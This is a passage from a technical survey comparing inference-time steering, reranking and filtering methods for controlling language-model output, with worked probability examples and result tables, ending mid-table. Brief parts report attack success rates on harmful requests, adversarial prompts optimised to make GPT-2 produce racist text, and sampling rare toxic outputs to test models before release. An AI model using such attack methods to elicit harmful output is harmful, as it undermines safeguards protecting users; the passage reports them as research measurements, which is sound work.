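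The gradients made a real difference on the harmful requests from the earlier test of best-of-64. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, attacks succeeded 26% of the time with the full method and 38% of the time when the base model proposed the segments without nudging tokens. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* also varied the entropy threshold on 100 of these requests:

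| Entropy threshold | Nudging tokens as a share of the text | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.2% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 9.7% | 26% |
| 2.0 | 6.3% | 38% |
| 2.5 | 3.1% | 38% |

With natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.5 is that of an even choice between four or five tokens. Intervening more often than at this threshold hardly helped, but intervening slightly less often lost most of the benefit of the gradients. An operator would have to find this threshold for each model and task, and the paper uses higher ones for longer texts.

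Each intervention needs a backward pass through the reward model and several rewrites, so generation can still be slow even with few interventions. The method took 367 minutes on 100 difficult exam questions that call for long answers, compared with 1,293 for best-of-64 and 1,455 for ARGS. But on short chat answers of up to 150 tokens, it was the slowest of the three, at 252 minutes compared with 201 and 212.

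### Comparing the costs

How much computation steering adds, relative to ordinary generation, depends on the sizes of the helper and base models. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* estimates the number of arithmetic operations per token for helpers based on GPT-2. With GPT-2 Large as the base model, GeDi multiplies the computation by 1.9, DExperts by 3.0 and RAD by 3.4. With the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the factors fall to 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, because the base model needs about ninety times as much computation while the helpers stay the same size. PPLM's factor stays at 4 because its gradients pass through the base model. That figure is an underestimate because it assumes only one update per token. By the same method of counting, ten updates would multiply the computation by about 31.

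A 3% overhead is possible only if a very small model can detect the attribute. That may be true of crude toxicity, but work on chat models generally uses reward models with billions of parameters. For ARGS, Khanov and colleagues built both the base model and the reward model from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, so with ten candidates per step it needs roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary generation. A 7-billion-parameter GenARM model that steers a 70-billion-parameter base model adds only about a tenth to the computation, because it runs once per token rather than once per candidate.

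The table's last column shows whether the score for a candidate token describes the present prefix or, like a future predictor's, the finished text.

| Design | Access to the base model | What someone has to train | Extra work per token | Present or future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Activations and gradients | A one-layer classifier, or nothing with a word list | 3–10 forward and backward passes through the base model | Present, plus a blend of next tokens |
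| GeDi | Next-token probabilities | One small language model on labelled texts | Two passes through the small model | Future, based on its training texts |
| DExperts | Logits, or the log-probabilities of the top 100 tokens | An expert and an anti-expert | One pass through each | Future, based on their training texts |
| CAIF | Probabilities of the top 100 tokens | Nothing, if a classifier exists | 100 classifier runs over the whole text so far | Present |
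| RAD | Logits of the top 20–50 tokens | A left-to-right reward model on labelled prefixes | One new token per candidate, with stored vectors | Future, based on its training texts |
| ARGS | Scores of the top 10–40 tokens | Nothing, if a reward model exists | One reward-model run per candidate | Present |
| GenARM | Next-token probabilities | A reward model on pairs of answers | One pass through the reward model | Future, with all continuations counted equally |
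| Gradient-guided reward optimisation | Next-token probabilities and the ability to insert tokens | Nothing, if a reward model exists | Reward-model gradients and rewrites, at about one token in ten | Present, up to the end of the current segment |

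## Why steered text differs from filtered text, and how to correct it

Steering matches rejection filtering only if it multiplies each token's probability by the exact chance that the classifier will accept the finished text. Practical designs depart from this by scoring the text so far instead of predicting the finished text, rescaling the probabilities after every token, raising the classifier's score to a power, and making errors in predicting how a text will end. The steered texts may all pass the classifier and still differ greatly from filtered ones. Correction methods draw extra samples, train a better model to sample from, or delete tokens and try again.

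### Scoring the prefix rather than its future

Suppose a program in the two-word example leaves the first word alone and blocks only unsafe endings. Every text is then safe, but B still comes first half the time, compared with a tenth of the time after filtering. The program's divergence from the base model is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05), or 1.204 nats. The filter's divergence is 0.693 nats, the lowest possible for a system that produces only safe texts. The extra divergence comes from "B, safe", which the base model rarely produces and the program produces as often as "A, safe".

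Programs that enforce a rule token by token behave this way. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may exceed five letters. The program can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then has no sensible way to continue.

Kim and colleagues describe a subtler case, a rule against the word "malaria". Filtering would make openings such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" less common, because many of their continuations contain the word. Blocking the word leaves those openings as common as before. Requiring a word causes a similar problem. A program can force "amazing" into every text by preventing the text from ending until the word appears, but this doesn't make the early tokens more likely to lead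 towards it. In a simple experiment, Kim and colleagues found that this method approximated filtering poorly.

### Rescaling after every token

A filter rescales probabilities once, over finished texts, whereas steering rescales them at every step. Before rescaling, the blocking program gives "A, safe" a probability of 0.45 and "B, safe" 0.05, which are the right proportions. It then divides by 0.9 after A and by 0.1 after B so that the ending probabilities sum to one, which raises both texts to 0.5. This discards the evidence that B is a bad start, which is that a text starting with B has only a 0.1 chance of ending safely.

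Rescaling does no harm when the predictor is exact, because the divisor at each step equals the value the predictor already gave the prefix, so the two cancel. They also cancel when the predictor is consistent, meaning that each prefix's value is the average of the values one token later. NADO's training encourages this consistency, but ordinary regression does not. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves that a consistent predictor's errors don't grow with the length of the text. Such a predictor is exact for some slightly different classifier, so steering with it samples correctly from a slightly wrong target.

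### Raising the classifier's score to a power

Squaring a prediction changes it, whereas squaring a yes/no verdict on a finished text does not, because 0² is 0 and 1² is 1. The chances of 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B become 0.81 and 0.01, so the steered model chooses A 98.8% of the time instead of 90%. Every text is still safe if the program blocks unsafe endings, but "B, safe" falls from 10% of the output to 1.2%. With an exponent of 30, which later researchers used for GeDi, and no length normalisation, "B, safe" would appear about once in 4 × 10²⁸ texts.

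An exponent can also repair an underconfident predictor. If the predictor gave 0.75 to A and 0.25 to B, squaring them would restore the correct nine-to-one ratio. This may explain some of the benefit researchers get from large exponents. But a predictor is rarely underconfident by the same amount at every prefix, so one exponent for the whole text will be too strong in some places and too weak in others.

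### Errors in predicting the ending

Small errors can build up over a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* illustrates this with a base model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability and a classifier that accepts texts without a c, so filtered texts contain a and b in equal shares on average. Suppose the predictor is exact except that it scores a prefix 10% too high when it ends in a. Steering then chooses a with probability 52.4%. In a text of 100 letters, the extra two or three a's are hard to notice. At 10,000 letters, filtered texts have about 5,000 a's and seldom stray from that by more than 150, while steered texts average about 5,240, so almost no steered text has a count typical of filtered ones.

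Timing errors can be just as damaging. Suppose the predictor is one token late, so it gives each prefix the correct score for that prefix without its last token. All the candidates for the next token then get the same score, and steering has no effect. In the paper's example, this happens even though every score is within a factor of two of the correct one.

Reward models trained only on finished answers have a more basic problem. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* cites a 2024 result, by several of the same researchers, that such models can give arbitrary scores to prefixes. A steered model may therefore choose the worse of two continuations even if the reward model ranks finished answers perfectly.

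Training on prefixes doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. The PARGS method assumes that the opening of a preferred answer is better than the opening of the rejected one. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, and B to both C and D, and that A, C and D share an opening. That opening loses two of its three comparisons with B's opening, so PARGS gives it the lower score, even though it can lead to the best answer.

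The paper makes a similar objection to Controlled Decoding. Suppose "Maybe" leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal chance and "Yes" always leads to 4. The average rewards are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding favours "Yes", although only "Maybe" can lead to a reward of 6. If the base model finds both words equally likely and β is 1, the tilted distribution gives "Maybe" a probability of 79%, while Controlled Decoding gives it 2%.

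However, the paper's proposed remedy has a different target from the filter's, namely the text with the highest reward. The remedy scores each prefix by its best possible ending. In the two-word example, A and B can both end safely, so they would get the same score, and B would again come first half the time.

### Importance weights

The most general correction is to draw several steered texts and choose among them using *importance weights*. A text's weight is its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the steered program, or zero if the classifier rejects it. For the blocking program, "A, safe" has weight 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 and "B, safe" has weight 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. These weights are the numbers the program divided by when rescaling, so it can compute them as it writes.

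The program then returns one of its drafts at random, with probability proportional to weight. It returns an A text 70% of the time with two drafts, 83% with four, and 88% with ten, approaching the correct 90% as the number of drafts grows. The average weight is also an unbiased estimate of the acceptance rate Z, which is 0.5 here.

Weights can correct all four causes of the difference, as long as the steered program can produce every acceptable text. A program that samples only from the 200 most probable tokens, as FUDGE does, doesn't meet this condition, because a text it never produces can't receive a weight.

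If the largest possible weight is known, rejection can correct the steered text exactly. The program keeps every A text and one in nine B texts. This takes 1.8 drafts on average, compared with two for the filter, so blocking the unsafe endings saves little. For real models, the largest weight is usually unknown.

Long texts need many more drafts, because the weights multiply. Suppose a text consists of twenty independent copies of the two-word example. Filtered texts start eighteen of the pairs with A on average, whereas the blocking program's drafts start ten with A. Only about one in 5,000 of those drafts starts eighteen or more pairs with A. With a few dozen drafts, the program would be choosing among texts that are all unlike the filtered ones.

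### Sequential Monte Carlo

*Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) avoids much of this waste by choosing among texts while they are still short. The program keeps several partial texts, called particles, and extends each by one token. It then gives each particle a weight for that step,

[p(w | s) / q(w | s)] × [ψ(sw) / ψ(s)],

where q is the distribution from which it drew the token w, and ψ is a score for prefixes. Next it *resamples*: it fills each place in a new set with a copy of an old particle, chosen at random in proportion to the weights. Promising prefixes may get several copies and poor ones usually disappear. The cycle repeats until the texts are complete, and at the last token the classifier's verdict on the finished text replaces ψ(sw).

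In the two-word example, suppose the base model generates two A's and two B's as the first words of four particles. With exact predictions, each A gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each B gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The A's have 3.6 of the total weight of 4, so each particle in the new set starts with A with probability 0.9.

In *twisted* SMC, ψ is a future predictor, called a twist function. Zhao and colleagues show that the best twist is the exact factor from the earlier section. A poor twist makes SMC less efficient but doesn't change what it converges to. When the weights from every step are multiplied, the intermediate values of ψ cancel, as the exact predictor's values did, leaving only the base probability and the final verdict. With too few particles, though, SMC can discard a good prefix before the final verdict, and many of the surviving particles may share the same opening.

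Designers therefore have a fair amount of freedom in choosing the twist. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which uses SMC with small language models, notes that they can write it by hand, for example by rewarding unfinished sentences that contain words typical of the required construction. The main restriction is that the twist may give a prefix a score of zero only if every possible completion is unacceptable, because the program permanently discards prefixes that score zero.

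Zhao and colleagues tested twisted SMC on an event so rare that filtering could need hundreds of thousands of drafts. They used a 33-million-parameter children's-story model and looked for stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding such outputs helps test a model before release. Importance weighting of the base model's own drafts generally found none. SMC with a learned twist came close to exact sampling, but only with many particles. When the twist also steered the choice of tokens, the method needed orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling made no further difference because the twist predicted the outcome well enough to leave little to correct.

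They also measured how far single steered texts, without resampling, were from the targets. The targets were toxic stories from the same model and one-star product reviews from GPT-2 Medium.

| How the researchers trained the predictor or model | Toxic stories | One-star reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained as in FUDGE | 3.24 nats | 1.01 nats |
| Predictor trained contrastively | 1.11 nats | 0.55 nats |
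| Model retrained with PPO | 0.98 nats | 1.04 nats |

Contrastive training raises the predictor's score on prefixes of texts from the target and lowers it on prefixes that the predictor currently scores highly. On the toxic stories, it left about a third as much divergence as FUDGE's training did, and on the reviews just over half as much, though both base models were small even for 2024.

### Adaptive weighted rejection sampling

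SMC still has to draw each token and compute its weight, and for a strict rule that can mean checking the whole vocabulary. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS), by Lipkin and colleagues, avoids this by drawing a token from the base model and checking only that token. If the token breaks the rule, AWRS removes it from the candidates, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws again. The first token that passes has exactly the same distribution as if AWRS had checked every token.

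The correction also needs the divisor, the total probability of all permitted tokens, which the program hasn't computed. AWRS estimates it by continuing to draw until a second token passes. The estimate is

(1 − r) / (n + 1),

where r is the total base probability of the tokens that failed before the first success, and n is the number of failures in both rounds.

After the earlier prefix "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has probability 0.44, so a rule that forbids it has a true divisor of 0.56. Both draws pass 31% of the time, giving an estimate of 1. "All" comes up in the second round 25% of the time, giving an estimate of 0.5, and in the first round 44% of the time, giving an estimate of 0.56/2 = 0.28. Each estimate is rough, but their average is exactly 0.56, and an unbiased estimate is enough for SMC to converge to the right distribution.

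The saving is large because language models usually put most of their probability on tokens the rule permits. On a pattern-matching task, AWRS typically checked two or three tokens per step. Sampling this way without the correction took 0.13 seconds per text and was about as accurate as checking the whole vocabulary, which took 6.91 seconds. Lipkin and colleagues also used Llama models with 8 billion parameters to compare the corrected method with simpler ones. The figures are the share of correct outputs, except for molecules, where they are a drug-likeness score from 0 to 1.

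| Task | Base model | Rule at each token, uncorrected | Filtering ten drafts | AWRS with SMC, five particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| JSON documents | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Planning goals | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Molecules | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pattern matching | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Generation took 2.6 to 5 times as long with the correction as without it. The correction helped most with planning goals and not at all with molecules or patterns, where the rule permits a prefix only if some valid ending exists. Such a rule prevents dead ends but doesn't ensure the right proportions, because it would still treat A and B alike. This distortion doesn't show up in accuracy scores.

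AWRS assumes a yes/no rule that never rejects a prefix that has an acceptable completion. Grammars and file formats can provide such a rule, but a toxicity classifier usually can't, because it may reject an alarming opening that could still end harmlessly.

### GUARD: training a better model to filter

Another approach is to train the base model until most of its texts pass, and then filter out those that still fail. Kim and colleagues call their version GUARD. They include the filter because training alone generally can't produce the same distribution as filtering. Ordinary fine-tuning never lowers a token's probability to exactly zero, so some unacceptable text always remains possible.

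They also prove a deeper limit that assumes P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but not to find. Suppose a model writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a filter quickly checks the solution and accepts the text if it is right. A model that reproduced the distribution of accepted text token by token would have to give zero probability to every puzzle with no solution. Its token probabilities would then show whether a puzzle is solvable, which no fast program can determine for some kinds of puzzle if P ≠ NP.

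The theorem shows that for some base models and filters, no efficient token-by-token model can match the filtered output. It doesn't show that this is true of filters for toxicity or sentiment. The same limit applies to steering, because an efficient exact predictor would turn the base model into a model that the theorem rules out.

GUARD's other theorem separates the cost of filtering from the distortion. Let q be the filter's distribution, t the trained model, t′ the distribution after filtering t, and Zₜ the share of t's texts that pass. Then

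KL(q‖t) = KL(q‖t′) + log(1/Zₜ).

In the two-word example, the left side is 0.693 nats if t is the unchanged base model, all of it from rejected drafts. If t is the program that blocks unsafe endings, every draft passes but the proportions are wrong, so the left side is 0.368 nats, all from distortion. Neither term on the right can be negative, so training that lowers the left side limits both.

To lower it, GUARD draws texts from the model in training, keeps those that pass, and moves the model towards them, weighting them so that the goal remains the original base model's proportions. At first almost nothing passes, so training starts by prompting the model for the attribute. In the "amazing" experiment, this raised the acceptance rate to 0.416, so the average number of drafts fell from 435 to 2.4. For the stories with a positive last sentence, the rate rose to 0.306 and the average fell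 from 200 drafts to 3.3. Reaching these rates took 800,000 training samples for "amazing" and up to 1.5 million for the stories.

Prompting without training also raised the acceptance rate, but it distorted the output much more. "Amazing" tended to appear near the start of the text, whereas it could appear anywhere in the plain filter's texts. The average similarity between texts (higher means less variety) was 0.365 for the plain filter, 0.372 for GUARD and 0.488 for filtered prompting. The sad stories also turned cheerful too early. All of these outputs satisfied the classifier, so the distortion was visible only by comparison with the plain filter's texts.

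GUARD removes most of the waste but leaves some of the distortion. Kim and colleagues tried to remove the remaining distortion with a random walk between finished texts, which converges to the filter's distribution but too slowly to be practical. GUARD also requires access to the model's weights, or at least a model that one can train, and the training must be repeated for each new attribute.

### Backtracking

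SMC drops a bad prefix if it has better ones to copy. A program with only one text can delete tokens instead. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* introduces VGB, which randomly deletes tokens in a way that corrects the predictor's errors. A "process verifier" is a model that scores unfinished text.

VGB moves up and down a tree of prefixes. At each step, it does nothing with probability one half, which helps the walk converge. Otherwise it adds a token or deletes the last one. As in ordinary steering, adding token w to prefix s has weight p(w | s) × V̂(sw), where V̂ is the predictor's estimate. Deleting the last token of s has weight V̂(s).

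Suppose the predictor can't distinguish A from B in the two-word example and gives both 0.5. After A, the safe ending has weight 0.9 × 1 and deletion has weight 0.5, so when the program moves, it finishes the text 64% of the time. After B, the safe ending has weight 0.1 and deletion still has weight 0.5, so when the program moves, it deletes B 83% of the time. Over a long walk, the program spends nine times as long at "A, safe" as at "B, safe", the same ratio that filtering produces. Ordinary steering with the same predictor would produce them equally often.

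The walk gets the proportions right because the time it spends at a finished text depends only on the text's base probability and the final verdict. Deleting tokens also helps with the late predictor described above, because a score that arrives too late to guide the choice of a token can still show that the last token was a mistake.

The guarantee requires an exact verdict on finished texts and estimates within a fixed factor of the truth at every prefix. The number of steps then grows roughly with the square of the text's length, which is a million for 1,000 tokens. The walk may also stop on an unfinished text and have to be rerun, though a known modification avoids most of this extra computation. If the estimates are accurate only on average, the paper proves only that VGB gives most of the target's typical texts at least a reasonable share of their proper probability. It may still write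 other texts too often.

The researchers saved time in their experiments by stopping at the first finished text, which they acknowledge can bias the output. In the example above, this shortcut would return an A text 79% of the time, better than 50% but short of 90%.

VGB's practical gains were modest but fairly consistent, and they generally took extra computation. On the task with the letters a, b and c, VGB stayed closer to the filter's distribution than ordinary steering did, and its advantage grew with length. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of lengths by about a quarter. It made no clear difference to the types of object in the tests or the share of distinct ones. When the same model wrote 32-token sentences without the letter "e", a task with no trained predictor, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent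 than those from simple blocking.

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) shows that a run of VGB corresponds to a run of a certain particle method, so backtracking and SMC are closely related. SMC is much easier to run in parallel. Its parallel running time grows in proportion to the text's length, while VGB's grows with at least the square of the length. But SMC needs several particles, because with only one, resampling has nothing to choose between. The paper therefore adds a rejection step to SMC and proves a guarantee that holds even for a single particle.

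## Steering, reranking and filtering compared on the same tasks

Most of the experiments described so far compare similar methods. A few compare steering with reranking or filtering on the same base model, and the same approach does not always do better. The results depend heavily on how often the base model already produces text with the desired attribute, how good the classifier is, and how much computation each method uses.

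### PPLM's four-way test

*Plug and Play Language Models* compares texts generated by GPT-2 alone, with reranking, with PPLM steering, and with both. Steering and reranking used the same attribute model. The researchers drew ten texts at a time and discarded repetitive ones. For topics they then kept the three texts with the highest scores, and for sentiment only the top one. Three people compared each pair of texts without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the percentage of texts that the majority judged to have the attribute.

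| Target | GPT-2 alone | Reranking | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven topics | 11.1 | 15.8 | 46.9 | 51.7 |
| Sentiment, overall | 19.3 | 41.5 | 39.6 | 73.7 |
| Positive sentiment | 3.7 | 28.1 | 41.5 | 74.8 |
| Negative sentiment | 34.8 | 54.8 | 37.8 | 72.6 |
| Clickbait style | 36.3 | 48.9 | 33.3 | 60.7 |

On topics, steering quadrupled the success rate, while reranking barely raised it. On sentiment, the two methods did about equally well, and combining them worked far better than using either alone. The paper's explanation is that GPT-2 writes negative sentences fairly often, so a batch of drafts usually contains some. The results for each sentiment mostly support this. More than a third of GPT-2's texts were already negative, and reranking raised that share by 20 points, while steering raised it by only 3. Few were positive, and steering raised that share by 38 points. For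 clickbait, which GPT-2 also wrote often, steering alone did slightly worse than no control.

The base rate can't be the whole explanation, though, because reranking also worked well on positive sentiment, which was rarer than most of the topics. The selection rule matters too. Keeping three texts out of ten can multiply the success rate by at most 3.3, so even a perfect scorer couldn't have raised the topic figure above 37%, which is less than steering achieved. Keeping one in ten allows up to a tenfold rise, and reranking for positive sentiment produced a nearly eightfold one. The topic scorer also seems to have been weak at ranking, since using it multiplied the success rate by only 1.4.

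Steering GPT-2 towards a sentiment lowered the raters' average fluency score from 3.54 to 2.79 on a scale from 1 to 5. Reranking the steered texts raised the score to 3.29, perhaps because it removed repetitive drafts. Perplexity did not reflect the loss of fluency, as it was 42.1 without steering and 41.8 with it. For topics, the program made three updates per token instead of ten, and fluency fell only from 3.60 to 3.39.

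The researchers also compared PPLM plus reranking with weighted decoding, which for sentiment meant multiplying each token's probability by the classifier's score for the text so far. Weighted decoding succeeded 18.9% of the time, about as often as GPT-2 alone had in the four-way test, compared with 61.1% for PPLM plus reranking, so one steering method's failure is weak evidence about the others. The same PPLM configuration had scored 73.7% in the four-way test, which shows that human scores also depend on what the raters are comparing. CTRL, which learned control labels in training, did slightly better than PPLM plus reranking on sentiment (76.7% against 70.0%) and slightly worse on topics (50.0% against 56.0%).

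Steering with PPLM reduced the share of toxic texts from 10% to 6% for the prompt "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but the share rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". With adversarial prompts, which are strings optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text, the average share fell from 63.6% to 4.6%, a statistically significant drop. The experiment included no filter, but at the average unsteered rates, a filter with a perfect classifier would have needed about 1.1 drafts per text for the ordinary prompts and 2.7 for the adversarial ones.

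### Filtering the training data, filtering the output, and steering

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and compared three defences against toxic text: filtering the training data, filtering the output, and PPLM. For the first, they removed toxic documents from the training data and retrained the model. The strictest setting left only 22% of the documents. The output filter drew up to four continuations and returned the first with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none qualified, it returned the one with the lowest score, so it was a capped rejection filter with reranking as the fallback.

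To measure toxicity, they used Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier trained on online comments. They generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt and counted how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5.

| Defence | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest training-data filter | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| PPLM | 5% | 25% | 76% |
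| Output filter | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| PPLM and output filter | 1% | 3% | 23% |
| Training-data and output filters | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| All three | 0% | 1% | 8% |

The output filter did much better than PPLM, although it drew at most four continuations. The two methods used different classifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between filtering and steering. The filter used a fine-tuned BERT, a full neural language model, while PPLM used a single layer on top of the base model. A steering method with a better classifier might have closed some of the gap. Adding PPLM to the output filter further reduced failures on toxic prompts, from 31% to 23%, and adding the strictest training-data filter reduced them to 8%.

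Filtering the training data made the model worse at predicting text. With the strictest filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a standard language-modelling test, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. But people who read short continuations rated the texts from all the methods about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as the original model's, with differences of at most 4%.

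### Where people disagreed with the automatic scores

Failure rates were so close to zero that Welbl and colleagues doubted further reductions in the automatic score would mean much, so they asked people to rate 300 continuations from each system, with at least three raters for each text. The raters agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

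Human raters generally also found less toxicity in the output of systems with lower Perspective scores, which confirmed that the defences worked on average. But after strong detoxification, they judged most of the texts that Perspective still scored as likely toxic to be harmless.

This is to be expected from an imperfect classifier once most of the toxic text is gone. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If a tenth of all texts are toxic, 91% of the flagged texts are toxic. If only one text in a thousand is toxic, the figure falls to 8%. Lowering the score further then mostly removes harmless text.

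Much of that harmless text mentioned minority groups. Of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Cutting continuations off after 20 tokens caused other errors, because the cut could split a word and leave a fragment that looked like an obscenity. Human and automatic scores tended to agree better on longer continuations.

### Text about and by minority groups

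Welbl and colleagues then measured how well the models predicted text about different groups, using *loss*, the logarithm of perplexity, where higher means worse prediction. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering the training data raised the loss for both, but more for women. Among ethnic groups, the original model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised the loss on that text the most. Filtering therefore introduced a new bias rather than enlarging an old one.

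Filtering widened an existing gap between dialects. The original model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans, with losses of 5.53 and 4.77 respectively. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu and colleagues had also found that detoxification did more damage to the modelling of African American English. Welbl and colleagues extended that work to more models, datasets and groups.

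The automatic scores also exaggerated the effect of a prompt's dialect on toxicity. When the prompts were tweets in African American English, the strictly filtered model produced at least one continuation with a high toxicity score 22% of the time, compared with 14% for the other dialect. But human raters gave the two sets of continuations average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the margin of error.

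These losses come from filtering the training data, and it is harder to tell what an output filter does to coverage. In Welbl and colleagues' test, choosing the best of several samples raised the loss by a similar amount for every group, between 0.09 and 0.13 per token. But they also proved that loss can't reliably reveal whether a filter suppresses some groups' texts more than others'. If ε is the filter's minimum acceptance rate, the loss per token on a document of n tokens can rise by at most −ln(ε)/n, because the filter makes one decision per document and the loss averages its effect over all the tokens. With an ε of 1% and documents of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.046, so a filter could suppress 99% of the texts about female actors while barely raising the loss.

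The false-positive rates are more informative. If a classifier wrongly rejects 30% of harmless texts about one group and 5% of other harmless texts, filtering reduces the first kind by about a quarter relative to the second. Steering with the same classifier would introduce the same bias, and a large exponent could make it worse.

### Best-of-20 against token-level steering

Those experiments used models that predate modern chat assistants. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) made a more current comparison using 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained one model to score an answer's helpfulness, r, and another to score its harmfulness, c, and combined the scores as r − λc. The larger λ is, the more helpfulness the system gives up to avoid harm.

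Their method, LARA, adds a limit on the average harm score to the KL-penalised objective described earlier, and sets λ from that limit. For a given λ, the best solution is the tilted distribution with reward r − λc. Raising λ never increases that distribution's average harm, so binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the limit. Chittepu and colleagues ran this search with 20 sampled answers to each of 2,000 prompts, and took a value from the top of the estimated range as a precaution.

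The harm limit has to be one that reranking can reach. With best-of-20 on the Llama model, the average harm score was −3.50 at λ = 0 and −4.13 at λ = 0.6, the value set by LARA. Reaching −4.52 required a λ of 17.4. No λ could meet a limit of −5, because reranking can't return an answer safer than the safest of its drafts.

Chittepu and colleagues used the combined score for best-of-20 and for three token-level methods: ARGS, PARGS, and CD-Q, the version of Controlled Decoding that learns from its own predictions. They also tested two methods that retrain the model, Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO. Two 7-billion-parameter models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, scored the Llama model's answers to 1,024 prompts. By these scores, Safe-RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness overall, and best-of-20 had the best balance among the methods that don't retrain the model. Best-of-20's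 answers were more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless. The token-level methods reduced harm but made the answers less helpful than those of the uncontrolled model.

GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, gave a broadly similar ranking, but it rated CD-Q much higher and scored best-of-20 similarly with and without the harm penalty. Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini was scoring helpfulness and harmlessness as one quality, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised scorers. That is plausible, but the penalty may also have changed the answers in ways that mainly affected scores from models like those used for selection.

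CD-Q did best among the token-level methods, as expected, since it is the only one that predicts the reward of the finished answer. But Chittepu and colleagues tested all three at a single control strength, so a different setting might have improved their results. They also didn't test Controlled Decoding on blocks of text, where Mudgal and colleagues had found it most effective.

### Detoxification by changing the prompt's vectors

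*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) introduced TIDE, a method between steering and filtering. Like a filter, TIDE generates a continuation, scores it for toxicity and stops if the score is low enough. If the score is too high, it keeps the words of the prompt but adjusts their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model, and tries again.

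TIDE makes eight or sixteen copies of the embeddings, adds different random noise to each, then generates a continuation from every copy and scores its toxicity. It estimates the gradient by averaging the noise, weighted by how it changed the toxicity score. TIDE then takes a step against this gradient and repeats the process up to ten times, stopping once the score falls below 0.5. The changes are so small that the nearest words to the final embeddings are still those of the original prompt.

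Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE and several steering methods on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. They generated three 20-token continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1. The results below are for GPT-2 Large.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Average of the highest toxicity scores | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 63.9% | 0.591 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 56.2% | 0.527 | 4.18 |
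| GeDi | 25.0% | 0.297 | 7.46 |
| RAD, strength 50 | 12.0% | 0.209 | 5.50 |
| RAD, strength 100 | 4.6% | 0.134 | 7.21 |
| TIDE | 0.3% | 0.156 | 5.53 |

DExperts did far worse here than in its original tests, possibly because of the low temperature. Saglam and Kalogerias explain the similar failure of SASA, another steering method, in the same way. At a temperature of 0.1, one token often has nearly all the probability, so a modest adjustment rarely changes which token is chosen. At a temperature of 1.0, SASA's strongest tested setting reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 99.1% to 44.3%.

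TIDE's near-zero failure rate is weak evidence on its own, because the classifier that decided when to stop, Perspective API, also graded the results. Saglam and Kalogerias graded the continuations again with a different classifier, Detoxify. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE's advantage over RAD at similar perplexity shrank from 0.053 to 0.007. On the Qwen model, the advantage was 0.131 with Perspective and 0.146 with Detoxify. Most of the gain on GPT-2 was therefore specific to Perspective, but the gain on Qwen seems to have been real. Both graders were automatic, and the human ratings collected by Welbl and colleagues are a reason for caution about differences at such low levels of toxicity.

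The experiment also lacks a filtering or best-of-n baseline. On GPT-2, TIDE generated about 29 continuations for each prompt, so best-of-29 with the same classifier would have been the natural comparison. At a temperature of 0.1, the drafts would have been nearly identical, so a filter would have had little to choose from. At a temperature of 1.0, where TIDE used about 160 continuations per prompt, the drafts would have varied much more.

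### Counting discarded drafts and extra work

None of these experiments gave every method the same amount of computation. A fair count has to include the drafts a method discards and the extra work it does on each token. If one ordinary draft from the base model takes one unit of computation, then by the earlier estimate for PPLM, each update per token adds about three units. A draft with three updates per token therefore takes about 10 units, and one with ten updates takes about 31.

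| PPLM's test | Method | Units per text kept | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Reranking | 3.3 | 15.8% |
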